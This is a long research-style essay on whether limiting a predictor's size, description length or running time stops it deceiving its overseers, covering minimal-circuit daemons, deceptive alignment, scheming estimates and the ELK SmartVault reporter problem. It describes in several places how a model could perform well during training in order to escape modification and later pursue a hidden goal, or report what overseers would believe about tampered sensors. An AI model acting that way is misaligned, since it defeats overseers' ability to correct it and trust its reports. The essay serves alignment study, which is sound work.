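# When does restricting a predictor's complexity prevent it from deceiving its overseers?

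## What is being restricted, and what counts as deception

People increasingly act on forecasts from machine-learning models that they cannot check one by one. For example, a model might forecast the readings of several thousand gauges in a chemical plant, and engineers might use those forecasts to decide which valves to open. The engineers can have a few tanks inspected, but they rely on the model for the rest. They may hope that a sufficiently small or slow model cannot mislead them. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on which kind of limit they impose and which kind of misleading answer they have reason to fear.

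The model in this example is a predictor. Developers train it to forecast observations (or, in other settings, text), and other people rely on its answers. The engineers are its overseer. An overseer, which may be a person or a weaker AI system, judges the predictor's answers and rewards or rejects them. Many proposals also give the overseer an assistant, another AI system that helps to find errors or understand the situation.

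A predictor that forecasts the readings correctly can still mislead an overseer who asks about something else. Suppose one gauge has jammed at "normal" while the pressure in its tank climbs. A good predictor correctly forecasts that the gauge will show "normal". But if the engineers ask whether the pressure is safe and the model answers yes, the answer is wrong. Here, a misleading answer counts as deception if the model had the information to answer correctly, which is broader than the everyday meaning because it requires no motive.

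Deciding what information a model has is hard. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives no formal definition, but it lists signs that together make a strong case that a model knows the answer to a question. The question has to concern something definite in the world, and the model has to be able to predict how people use the relevant words. Most importantly, some feature of the model's computation has to track the fact in question, and that tracking has to be part of why the model predicts well. A predictor that correctly forecasts both the jammed gauge and the moment when a neighbouring pipe bursts presumably represents the real pressure somewhere, so its "yes" is deception. The same "yes" is only a mistake if the predictor extrapolates each gauge separately, without representing the tank at all.

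### Telling people what they will believe, and misleading them for a goal

Training labels can lead a predictor to deceive its overseers. To teach the predictor to answer questions, the engineers label cases that they understand. In these cases the true answer is also the answer an engineer would give, so good performance in training cannot show which of the two the model has learned to produce. If an engineer labels a case wrongly, training favours a model that copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues use the term "human simulator" for a component that gives the answer an engineer would give. For the jammed gauge it outputs "safe", because an engineer who looked at the gauge would think so.

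In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Yoshua Bengio (2025) proposes addressing this problem in the training data by marking verified facts and people's claims with different syntax. A user could then query the model's estimate of what is true separately from its prediction of what a person would say. Bengio argues that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. That conclusion requires the learned notion of a verified fact to generalize to matters that nobody could verify, which is where the overseer needs help.

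Deception can also come from a predictor's goal. In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) considers searching for an algorithm that predicted well in the past and using it to predict the future. The search may find what he calls a daemon, a goal-directed algorithm that predicts well because the search keeps only good predictors. Once circumstances change, its forecasts may serve its own goal at the user's expense.

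*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave this worry its standard form, deceptive alignment. The paper starts from a learned model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible outputs for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. That internal objective may differ from the one used in training. In the paper's example, an agent on a three-by-three grid is rewarded in training for reaching corner A, but its internal objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and developers can modify it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B three times, it does better by its own objective and makes no errors in training.

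This strategy benefits a model only if its internal objective extends beyond the next round of training, the model represents the fact that training selects for a different objective, and it expects the threat of modification to end. An algorithm whose misaligned objective covers only the current run would pursue that objective immediately, and training could then correct it.

A predictor can forecast deception by others honestly, for example by predicting that a supplier will lie about a delivery date. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, base their argument on this distinction between honestly predicting agents and being an agent that makes predictions to influence outcomes. Their research organisation, LawZero, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and addresses only the risk that the predictor itself develops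 hidden goals. It does not cover honest mistakes or larger agentic systems that developers build on top of the predictor.

Some of the cases that follow fall on one side of this distinction, and others involve both sides. The search for the smallest accurate circuit concerns goal-directed deception, whose closest mathematical analogue is the hidden trigger, which causes misbehaviour only on inputs with a secret pattern. The SmartVault thought experiment and the work on assistants mainly concern answers that match what people will believe. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, must handle both, because its guarantees must hold against a wrong answer whatever produced it. Experiments with weaker overseers must also handle both. Tests of models that reason in readable text mix the two as well. For instance, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covers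 excessive agreement with a user as well as lying and cheating.

### Description length, circuit size and running time

"Complexity" has several meanings in this literature, and a limit on one kind can leave another kind untouched.

Description length is the number of bits needed to write a model down. Its purest use is in Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight, however long they take to run. Practical training has rough counterparts, such as a regularizer (a penalty added to the training loss) that keeps a network's parameters small.

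Circuit size is the number of elementary operations in a fixed computation. In a Boolean circuit, these operations are gates, each of which turns one or two yes-or-no values into another. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) proposes making predictions by finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the known examples and applying it to new inputs. Even with the complete table of a function's outputs, it appears to be very hard to decide whether any circuit of at most a given size computes the function. Ilango, a computer scientist at MIT, offers evidence that this problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving NP-complete problems. Developers can therefore cap a model's size, but they are unlikely to know whether they have found the smallest one that fits the examples.

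Running time is the number of steps a model takes to produce an answer. A model can have a short description and a long running time, or the reverse. A program that applies the same physical law to every atom in a tank might fit on a page, but simulating one second of the tank's behaviour would take an enormous number of steps. A lookup table for thirty yes-or-no inputs needs 2^30 rows, just over a billion, but it answers any question with a single retrieval.

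| Model | Description length | Circuit size | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom-by-atom simulation from a short program | Small | Very large | Very long |
| Lookup table with a billion unrelated entries | Very large | Very large | Very short |
| A few fixed rules, as for tic-tac-toe | Small | Small | Short |

Circuit size is the strictest of the three. A circuit with s gates takes on the order of s log s bits to write down, and a computer can evaluate it in roughly as many steps. A small circuit is therefore both short and fast, whereas a short program may still take a long time to run.

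The choice of measure matters because different measures may have opposite effects on a model's internal workings. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that a penalty on description length favours internal optimizers and that a penalty on running time disfavours them. In their example, listing every turn of a long route through a maze takes many bits, whereas a general procedure for solving mazes is short, so a training process that rewards brevity may produce a maze-solver even though it only needed one route. A cap on the number of parameters has a similar effect, since training then has to get as much performance as possible from a small model. On this argument, an overseer who shrinks a model to make it harmless could encourage the internal optimization that worries them.

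A toy model from the same work shows where running time enters. Let P be the optimization power available in training, in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Let f(x) be the share of P that it takes to produce a model capable of x bits of search on its own. Training spreads what is left over N situations, each of which calls for a completely different policy. The total optimization power applied to each situation is then

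(P − f(x)) / N + x.

An extra bit of internal search is worthwhile if training needs fewer than N bits to produce it, where N is the number of unrelated situations the predictor faces. With ten thousand such situations, that threshold is generous. A limit on running time directly caps x, the amount of internal search, but a limit on description length need not, because a search procedure can be short. Hubinger and colleagues call the model's assumptions questionable, and the model supports at most a claim about a tendency.

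They also argue that a time penalty can make internal optimizers rarer but make those that remain less faithful to the intended objective. If an internal optimizer arises despite the penalty, it is more likely to have a crude objective that is quick to evaluate than an intended one that takes long to work out. They compare this to human evolution. A child avoids stubbing its toe because it hurts, and would need far more thought to avoid it by estimating the effect on its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

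### Why a limit might prevent deception

There is no standard way to classify the reasons for expecting a limit to help. The order below is for convenience, and a single proposal may rely on more than one reason.

The most ambitious hope is that a limit leaves no room for deceptive machinery. An algorithm that predicts well for an ulterior purpose has to contain that purpose and some reasoning that leads from it to good predictions. Christiano's intuition in *Open question* is that a smaller circuit could skip all this and just predict. This helps only if the limit is tight. If an honest predictor needs 990 billion gates and the developers allow a trillion, ten billion gates remain for other uses, and the developers are unlikely to know the true minimum. Even a tight limit might not exclude the human simulator, which is an alternative way of producing answers and need not be extra machinery.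 Bengio makes a related argument that goal-directed predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors, but this is reassuring only if training does not favour them.

A more modest aim is to keep the predictor within the range of what the overseer and assistant can check. The relevant measure is then the capability gap, meaning how much stronger the predictor is than its overseer on the task. A very large predictor may be acceptable if the assistant is strong, while even a small one may be too much for an unaided person to check. OpenAI's results are consistent with this, since larger and more capable models were generally better at monitoring another model's behaviour. But an overseer as capable as the predictor may still be unable to check its output, because producing something opaque can take far less computation than deciphering it. Christiano and colleagues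 point out that a person can encrypt a text that an equally intelligent observer would need exponentially long to recover.

Finally, a limit might favour honest answers if misleading ones take more computation. To mislead the engineers consistently, the predictor has to work out what they will believe. If it has already represented the real pressure while making its forecast, reporting that pressure may take less extra work, and a penalty on computation would then steer training towards honesty. The limit need not be near the minimum for this to work, since only the relative computation of the two behaviours matters. But the penalty could favour misleading answers when the predictor's internal model of the plant is vast and unfamiliar, because translating it into an engineer's terms could take more computation than imitating an engineer.

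### What a limit costs in usefulness

An engineer could rule out deception by replacing the model with a fixed rule that always outputs "unknown", so any serious proposal has to be judged against the predictor that developers would otherwise have built. If an unrestricted model performs far better with similar compute, somebody will have a strong incentive to deploy it, and the restricted model will protect few people. Christiano and colleagues therefore require a solution to be competitive, meaning that it runs in about the same time as the unrestricted model, predicts about as well, and takes a similar amount of computation to train.

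This burden is an example of what EA Forum's *Alignment tax* describes as the additional burden of making an AI system aligned, compared with an unaligned one. Developers can try to reduce the tax through better methods, or governments and companies can find ways to get everyone to accept it. Getting everyone to accept it becomes harder as the performance gap grows.

There is at least one measurement for current language models. OpenAI trained a family of models that spanned two orders of magnitude in the computing used for initial training, and compared how easily a monitor could detect properties of their behaviour, such as cheating, at matched levels of capability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But it used more computing per answer and was slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls the monitorability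 tax. The figures come from a single training run per model and from tests in mathematics, science and coding that resemble the training tasks. They also leave out waiting time, which may be the most serious drawback for an engineer who needs an answer urgently.

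## Choosing the smallest circuit that predicts well

Some loss of performance might be acceptable if a limit on size could rule out goal-directed deception altogether. In *Open question*, Christiano considers the tightest limit, asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon, a goal-directed algorithm that predicts well only while doing so serves its goal. One of his examples is the smallest circuit that predicts his behaviour to a given accuracy.

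Christiano doubts that the question matters much for its own sake, because almost all realistic training methods also favour short descriptions. But he thinks it resembles more important problems and is easier to reason about. He also suspects that daemons arise in Solomonoff induction because it allows too much computing power, and the question isolates that factor. A short program with unlimited running time could simulate a world in which intelligent creatures evolve, and those creatures might have reasons to influence the forecast. He suspects that the fastest way to solve a problem doesn't involve such a simulation.

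### Removing the decision to cooperate

Suppose a circuit of a million gates forecasts the gauge readings in the chemical plant. Of these gates, 950,000 compute the next readings. The other 50,000 check whether an accurate forecast currently serves the circuit's goal, and let the forecast through if the answer is yes. The answer is yes in every case the developers use to select the circuit, so an engineer could replace those 50,000 gates with a constant "yes" and get the same forecasts in those cases. The original circuit was therefore not the smallest, and the smaller one cannot switch to misleading forecasts later because it has no gates that could output "no".

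In another version of Christiano's intuition, a daemon that solves the problem does so through some computation inside the circuit, and a smaller circuit could do only that. Choosing the smallest circuit amounts to considering every way of extracting this computation, including ways that no engineer would think of.

The unproven step is separating the decision from the prediction. The gates in the example form two separate blocks, but in a real circuit the same gates might contribute to both. To forecast what the plant's operators will do, a circuit may need gates that work out which action best serves a goal, and a daemon could use those gates' output to make its own decision. Deleting them would make the forecasts worse. A proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists no matter how many gates the decision and the prediction share.

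Christiano notes that the tangle could even be cryptographic, in which case no efficient procedure could turn the daemon into the smaller circuit. This possibility rules out the most natural kind of proof, but the claim could still be true because it requires only that a smaller circuit exists. The claim also needs a definition of "daemon", and Christiano expected to find a usable one only in the course of solving the problem.

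### Problems that contain an agent

Readers of the post proposed problems whose smallest circuit seems to contain an agent. In one, a player trains a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games and uses the predictions to choose replies. A small, accurate circuit may have to reproduce the opponent's reasoning and so contain an adversary. If the opponent knows that later games will differ from the training games, it can use the training games to encourage replies with a serious weakness, so that the player wins throughout training and then loses the later games.

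Another reader gave an example that involves no opponent: the smallest circuit that can run any input program for a fixed number of steps. If the program simulates a person with goals, the circuit simulates that person too, even though it is the smallest circuit for its task.

Christiano replied that he would have to restrict the claim to "generic" problems, which have no goal-directed reasoning built into them. This excludes a lot of what people want to forecast, probably including his own example of predicting a person's behaviour. It leaves the narrower question of whether searching for a small circuit can introduce deception that the task did not already contain.

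Human evolution suggests that choosing the smallest circuit can at least introduce the wrong goals. Working out which action leads to the most descendants takes a great deal of computation, so people have simpler goals, such as eating tasty food and making allies. A small circuit that had to leave as many descendants as a human does, in a given range of environments, would probably pursue those simpler goals directly, and it would keep pursuing them outside that range. Christiano accepted this point and limited his argument to systems that have some other goal and perform the task only as a means to it. He considered the simpler goals more likely to arise but much easier to deal with. One reason may be that developers can detect a system that openly pursues them by testing it in a wider range of cases.

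### Circuits that learn for themselves

A different counterexample, from Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), persuaded Christiano. The paper begins with the hope that limiting a program's running time would prevent deception where limiting its length fails. Most short programs that search for ways to reach a simple goal would have a goal other than the intended one, and many would perform well in training in order to gain something afterwards. Such a program has to keep checking whether training is over, which takes time that an honest program doesn't need, so heavily penalising computation might eliminate it.

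Hubinger argues that this hope fails if the circuit has to learn. For example, a circuit might receive a year of records from an unfamiliar chemical plant and have to forecast the next readings. It could store a separate forecaster for every plant it might encounter, or it could contain a general procedure that fits a model to the records. If each stored forecaster took a million gates and the general procedure took ten billion, the procedure would be smaller if there were more than 10,000 possible plants. The smallest circuit would then search for a model and run it, and the circuit's size would guarantee nothing about the model it found. If the quickest way to search is to look for short programs that fit the records, the circuit may find the kind of program that the size limit was meant to exclude.

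The formal version describes a task T by its states, actions, starting distribution, rules for moving between states, and rewards. V_T(π) is the total reward that a policy π can expect on that task, and C(π, x) is true if π behaves deceptively from state x. Hubinger makes two assumptions about a set of N tasks:

- The smallest circuit whose average reward over the set is at least B works by searching for a good policy and then running it. He calls this circuit π_learn.
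- The set contains a task T_bad on which π_learn finds and runs a deceptive policy.

He then combines the whole set into a single task, T\*. At the start, chance picks one of the N tasks with equal probability and draws a starting state from it. From then on, only that task's rules and rewards apply, and no move leads from one task to another. The expected reward on T\* is therefore the average over the set:

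V_T\*(π) = (1/N) × (sum of V_T(π) over the N tasks).

A circuit earns at least B on T\* exactly when it earns at least B on average over the original set, so π_learn is the smallest such circuit in both cases. T\* includes the states of T_bad, so π_learn behaves deceptively somewhere in T\*, which makes the smallest circuit for this single task deceptive.

The derivation is valid, but one reply to *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* points out that it never uses the meaning of C. C could stand for "outputs a prime number" instead of "deceptive" and every line would still hold. The derivation does not use the assumption about searching either. On this reading, Hubinger has shown that two open questions are equivalent: whether the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive on one of them, and whether the smallest circuit for a single task can be deceptive. Hubinger agreed that the proof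 is more general than he had presented it, but answered that the account of searching is there to make the assumptions plausible. The case for deception therefore depends on that account rather than on the derivation.

Another critic finds the account implausible. Engineers use machine learning because they cannot write a good image classifier directly, but a direct classifier might still be smaller if someone found it. If a daemon's decision to cooperate can be removed to save space, then by the same reasoning a search should be replaceable by its result. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function (one shaped like a bowl). If the set of possible functions is large enough, stored answers take up too much room, and a step-by-step descent is hard to beat. The critic accepted that a table of answers would fail in such cases but still expected a collection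 of good rules of thumb to beat a general search. Neither side has a proof, and the answer probably depends on how varied the tasks are.

Whether trained networks learn internally is easier to study. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) compares two strategies available to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models: inferring the answer from examples in its input, and storing answers in its parameters during training. The study measures how hard each strategy is to learn by adding up the prediction error over 50,000 training steps. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, inferring from examples had a significantly lower total error. The paper proposes that the strategy that is easier to learn emerges earlier, whether or not it is the best one in the long run. This makes internal learning a realistic possibility, but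 inferring a character's label from a few examples is far from finding and running a program with its own goals. The strategy that is easier to learn also may not be the one that needs the fewest gates.

Christiano called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing "no" to his original question, but he did not give up on penalising computation. Suppose developers had a safe search method that penalised computation and worked as well as an unsafe one. A predictor that ran an unsafe search internally would have to justify its forecast to an overseer, and an overseer who understood the reasons for safe searching would trust a safely found model more. That overseer's rewards would push the predictor to search safely too. Christiano said it was totally unclear whether this could work at every level. The proposal also makes the complexity limit depend on a well-informed overseer, which the smallest-circuit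 argument had seemed to make unnecessary.

### Penalties on length and penalties on time

Ordinary training does not find the smallest circuit, but it may have a weaker bias towards short or fast models. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to estimate how much either bias would matter. He uses "schemer" to mean a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later.

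Training that selects for short descriptions appears to favour schemers, because almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming and training can select whichever of these goals takes the fewest bits. Carlsmith thinks the saving is tiny. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes up at most about a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the model.

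Even this probably overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to understand what its trainers want. A simpler goal therefore saves only the extra parameters needed to mark a complicated concept, rather than a simple one, as the goal. If the model had 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label could pick out any of them, so at one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 parameters.

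Schemers are at a disadvantage when computation time is limited, because they have to work out that good performance serves their goal and check whether the moment to act has come. If they sabotage anything in the meantime, they also have to conceal it. Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a network that performs at most 10,000 sequential steps per input, assuming that the decision to cooperate takes ten of them, or 0.1% of the available computation. That percentage is a thousand times the share of parameters that a simpler goal might save, but the comparison is loose because the two percentages measure different resources, and Carlsmith himself calls the calculation hazy. A model with memory might make the decision once and store the result, and other models might make it in parallel with useful work.

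Carlsmith concludes that the extra time a schemer needs probably counts against it more than its shorter length counts in its favor, but that larger influences, such as when developers stop training, could outweigh either effect. He estimates that a cap just 1% above what the best honest predictor needs would still leave ten times as much room as scheming requires. Developers can increase the pressure against scheming by giving models less time, but he warns that this may make them less capable in general.

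The argument about length has also drawn more basic objections. Carlsmith notes that a program's length depends on the programming language, one reason he prefers to count parameters. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute the related argument that training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. Critics replied that the count should cover algorithms, which are ways of computing an answer, instead of functions, which specify only the answer for each input. Two algorithms can give identical answers in training for different reasons. But it is disputed whether a neural network implements one definite algorithm. If it doesn't, it is unclear what a penalty on the algorithm's length would measure.

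In 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a broader "behavioral selection model", in which training favours motives that produce the behaviour it selects for. If an honest predictor and a schemer make identical forecasts throughout training, selecting on behaviour favours neither. The outcome could then depend on small differences in length and time, and on the order in which the model happened to learn things.

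### Evidence from trained networks

Recent experiments provide much better evidence of a preference for short solutions than of one for fast solutions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe learning as an attempt to minimise the total number of bits needed to write down a rule and then correct its errors:

total bits = bits for the rule + bits for the data, given the rule.

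Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits and leaves 0.5 bits of error per example, while an accurate rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The accurate rule is 900 bits longer and reduces the error by 0.4 bits per example, so it gives the shorter total only after 2,250 examples. A preference for brevity can therefore select a misleading shortcut when there is too little data. In the chemical plant, "the pressure is whatever the gauge shows" is a shorter rule than one that allows for jammed gauges. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same sequence as an ideal compressor.

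A smaller network is not necessarily more biased towards simple solutions. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites recent findings that larger networks often learn simple solutions even though they could represent very complicated ones. A cap on the number of parameters might therefore weaken this bias, contrary to the earlier suggestion by Hubinger and colleagues that a cap would act like a penalty on length. The bias also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces much of it to the activation function, the operation that each unit applies to its input, and finds real tasks on which the usual activation functions are not the best.

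None of these studies measures a preference for speed. A standard network performs the same number of operations on every input, whichever solution it has learned, so finishing its reasoning early has no direct benefit. Time can still matter indirectly if steps used for scheming are unavailable for prediction, an effect Carlsmith tries to estimate.

### Cohen and Hutter's case that imitators are safe

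*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends a kind of predictor without limiting its size. The model is trained to predict what a person would do, and its predictions then serve as its actions. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would use such control to allow human extinction. A model that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes strongly towards good imitations.

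The claim is only about extinction, so it doesn't rule out deception in the wider sense. People lie and make mistakes, so a faithful imitator will too. One critic also objected that nobody knows what people would do with sudden, total power over everyone else, because there are no cases to learn from.

Cohen and Hutter's reply to the argument for deceptive alignment is more relevant to predictors in general. A deceptively aligned imitator must contain a part that works out what a person would do and a part that decides whether to output the result. They point out that the only useful thing the second part can do during training is approve, and "a rock could do that". This is Christiano's argument about unnecessary gates, except that here gradient descent removes the unnecessary part. After each prediction, training slightly adjusts the parameters to make the correct answer more probable.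 A part that only chooses whether to approve has far too little influence to keep all the adjustments to its own parameters at zero. Those parameters should gradually change until they do something more useful or always approve.

This version does not require finding the smallest circuit, and it also covers the case where the two parts share parameters. Cohen and Hutter give the analogy of a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists behind audio recordings. If training continues with pictures alone, the network gets worse at recognising the artists. They expect that a capacity for choosing whether to cooperate would degrade in the same way if it went unused. But they say this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on the design of the network.

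They also question why the deciding part would hold the beliefs that scheming requires. To help with a prediction, it only has to understand the effects of its choices within the current computation. It has never observed its choices affect the outside world, and its task doesn't require it to believe that it will still exist after the next adjustment. A model of the world in which its choices reach beyond the computer is more complicated, so a preference for simple models should count against it. This argument is weaker for a predictor whose data includes descriptions of how developers train and deploy such systems.

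Cohen and Hutter even defend predictors that favour short descriptions against an argument Christiano made in 2016. He suggested that such a predictor might give substantial weight to the hypothesis that its data is broadcast by intelligent beings in a simulated world, who chose an important and exploitable world to imitate. The beings could then insert a well-timed error for their own benefit. Cohen and Hutter respond that a hypothesis that picks the same world directly, without any beings, is shorter. This is the same argument as the one for removing the daemon's decision, except that it measures size in bits of description instead of gates.

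In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) proved a guarantee for an imitator that can ask for help by handing control back to the person it imitates. If an event would have been unlikely with the person acting throughout, its probability under the imitator also has an upper bound; the imitator's requests for help also quickly become rarer. The guarantee relies on access to the person and does not require a small model.

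Developers of most deployed language models first train the model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for results, with a penalty for straying too far from the original predictor. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty is not reliable for controlling an advanced agent when the original model is a Bayesian predictor of a trustworthy person, which weighs hypotheses about that person by the evidence. So even if the first stage produces a safe imitator, the deployed system may not be safe.

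## The SmartVault: an honest reporter for a small predictor

Even a predictor with no goals of its own can mislead people if training teaches it to tell them what they would believe anyway. Christiano and colleagues study this problem with a thought experiment about the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The machinery can work together in ways the owner cannot follow, so an AI system operates it.

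The system relies on a predictor that takes some video from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. The owner rates some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate the ratings. The system then searches many possible action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video would get a high rating.

This search rewards any plan that makes the diamond look safe. Such a plan might lock out a thief, but it might also swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor's forecast is accurate in every case, because the camera will show what looks like the diamond. As with the jammed gauge, the predictor presumably represents the trick somewhere in its computation, and the owner would reject the plan if they knew about it.

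### Two reporters with the same training score

Developers can try to extract the information by adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. They can train it only on cases people understand, such as plans from a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder cases.

To make the possible outcomes concrete, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the owner both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the value of one affects the probabilities of others. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The owner's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad".

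A reporter called the direct translator converts one network into the other. It goes through the predictor's points until it finds the diamond, checks whether that point lies inside the vault, and reports the result. The human simulator ignores most of the predictor's network and works out what the owner would conclude from the predicted video and the actions.

The two reporters give the same answer in every case that the owner understands, so they get the same training score. When a picture hides a theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is in the vault.

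Better training data can rule out some human simulators. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. One person exploits flaw 9 and labels the resulting video, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this video wrong, but a reporter that simulates a person who checks all 100 flaws gets it right. That second reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics that no one knows.

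Extra sensors have a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") considers showing the owner readings that the predictor never had to forecast. A reporter could forecast those readings too, then work out what the owner would conclude from all the readings together. Some tampering might escape every possible sensor. In an extreme example, tiny machines replace the objects in the room with imitations and produce the right sound and a yolk if somebody cracks an egg.

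The distinction between the two reporters also appears in current work on language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality and then asking it to behave as if its evaluator were ideal. This may bring out more of what the model has learned, but the model could also meet the training objective by imitating the best evaluator in its data.

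Since both reporters may fit the data equally well, developers need another way to make training select the honest one. They could use a regularizer that penalises some property of the reporter itself.

### The crossing point for length

One natural choice is to penalise the reporter's length. Training then minimises

error on the training questions + λ × length of the reporter,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. When two reporters make the same errors, the shorter one wins. At first this seems to favour honesty. The human simulator has to contain the owner's entire model of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it. The direct translator only needs to specify where the owner's concepts appear in the predictor.

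However, the translator's length depends on the predictor, and the simulator's does not. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the owner's model of the world and the procedure for using it take 21 million bits. Suppose also that a translator needs 1 million bits of general machinery and 2 bits for each variable in the predictor. For a predictor with n variables, the lengths are

- direct translator: 1,000,000 + 2n bits
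- human simulator: 21,000,000 bits.

They are equal when n is 10 million.

| Variables in the predictor (invented) | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reporter that the penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 million bits | 21 million bits | Direct translator |
| 10 million | 21 million bits | 21 million bits | Neither |
| 100 million | 201 million bits | 21 million bits | Human simulator |

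Limiting the predictor's size therefore makes the length penalty work, provided the limit is below the crossing point. Above that point, a stronger penalty only makes the human simulator more likely.

The limit also needs a margin, because a human simulator copies people's labelling mistakes and so has a lower training error. Training prefers the translator only if

λ × (simulator's length − translator's length) > extra error from the wrong labels.

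The translator is 18 million bits shorter at 1 million variables but only 2 million bits shorter at 9 million, where the same penalty can therefore outweigh only a ninth as much error. Christiano and colleagues consider labelling errors manageable. For instance, developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better.

Developers can also raise the crossing point by training a separate reporter for each question. A translator that only reports whether the diamond is in the vault might be a tenth as long, or 100,000 + 0.2n bits. A simulator would still need most of the owner's model of the world to answer that question. With these invented numbers, the crossing point rises from 10 million to 104.5 million variables. An assistant that enlarges the owner's model of the world would also raise the crossing point, because the simulator would have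 to be longer.

The crossing point could also be much lower. A predictor that forecasts robberies must already model how people think, and the simulator could reuse that model. If this reduced the simulator's own length to 3 million bits, the crossing point would fall to 1 million variables. Preventing reuse would not solve the problem for large predictors, because the reporter could still learn its own model of people.

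It is less certain that the translator keeps growing. The report's example is a predictor that models the world in low-level physics and a reporter that must say how many people are in a room. Each extra layer between the predictor's variables and the owner's concepts (rigid objects, then molecules, atoms and fields) may require a more complicated translation. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example is not very realistic and that this growth could not continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They are more worried about messy differences between how the predictor and the owner represent the world, which may have no short explanation. But a larger predictor might benefit from representing the diamond's location explicitly, which would make the translation shorter.

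Real models are also unlikely to reason with one enormous Bayes net, so a size limit could be higher in practice than in the thought experiment. In the report's deliberately crude illustration, a method that works for idealised predictors with fewer than a billion parameters might also work for a realistic AI with up to a trillion, because most of the AI's parameters would not belong to a single model of the world. But developers cannot calculate the crossing point in advance, because nobody has a precise specification of the correct translation.

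### Simple laws and enormous models

Developers could not stay below the crossing point just by limiting the predictor's description length, because a short program can simulate a room atom by atom, and a translator would still have to identify people and diamonds among the atoms.

Christiano and colleagues work through a precise version based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

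In this imaginary world, the predictor has learned these rules and reasons about the histories of individual cells. People see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain these totals using a few familiar objects, such as a group of five live cells that moves diagonally. To answer "is there one of these objects here?", the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object and has to check for it. The human simulator counts the live cells in each block and works out which objects a person would infer from the counts.

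Now suppose that familiar objects are much larger, with five kinds that each occupy a million cells (another invented figure). A translator that stored one bit per cell would need about 5 million bits for the patterns, unless they had a shorter description. The owner's model would hardly grow, because "It moves diagonally" takes the same number of words for an object of any size, and writing a size of a million takes only six more digits than writing a size of five. The predictor's laws would be as short as before, because the rules of the game have not changed.

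Computing time follows the same pattern. The translator must check every cell in an object, so its work grows in proportion to the object's size. If people observe larger objects more coarsely, as the report assumes, the simulator's work grows more slowly.

The same example defeats another regularizer in the report, a penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors. The penalty should favour a translator, which gives gibberish if the details of its predictor change, over a simulator, which only has to find the predicted video. The penalty fails if the predictor has a short description, because a dishonest reporter can store that description and give nonsense answers whenever it is connected to a different predictor. The dishonest reporter then depends on the predictor's details as much as the translator does, and the stored description adds little to its length.

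One reason for doubt is that a real predictor needs a starting state for the world as well as laws. That state includes everything the predictor has learned about human psychology, and it takes many bits to describe. The report leaves the question partly open. If the counterexample holds, the limit has to apply to the number of variables the predictor actually computes. A cap on circuit size limits that number, since every computed variable needs at least one gate.

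### Penalising computing time

A penalty on the reporter's computing time has a better chance of working for large predictors, because a direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. A human simulator has to infer what happened from the video, using the owner's model of the world, to answer even one question.

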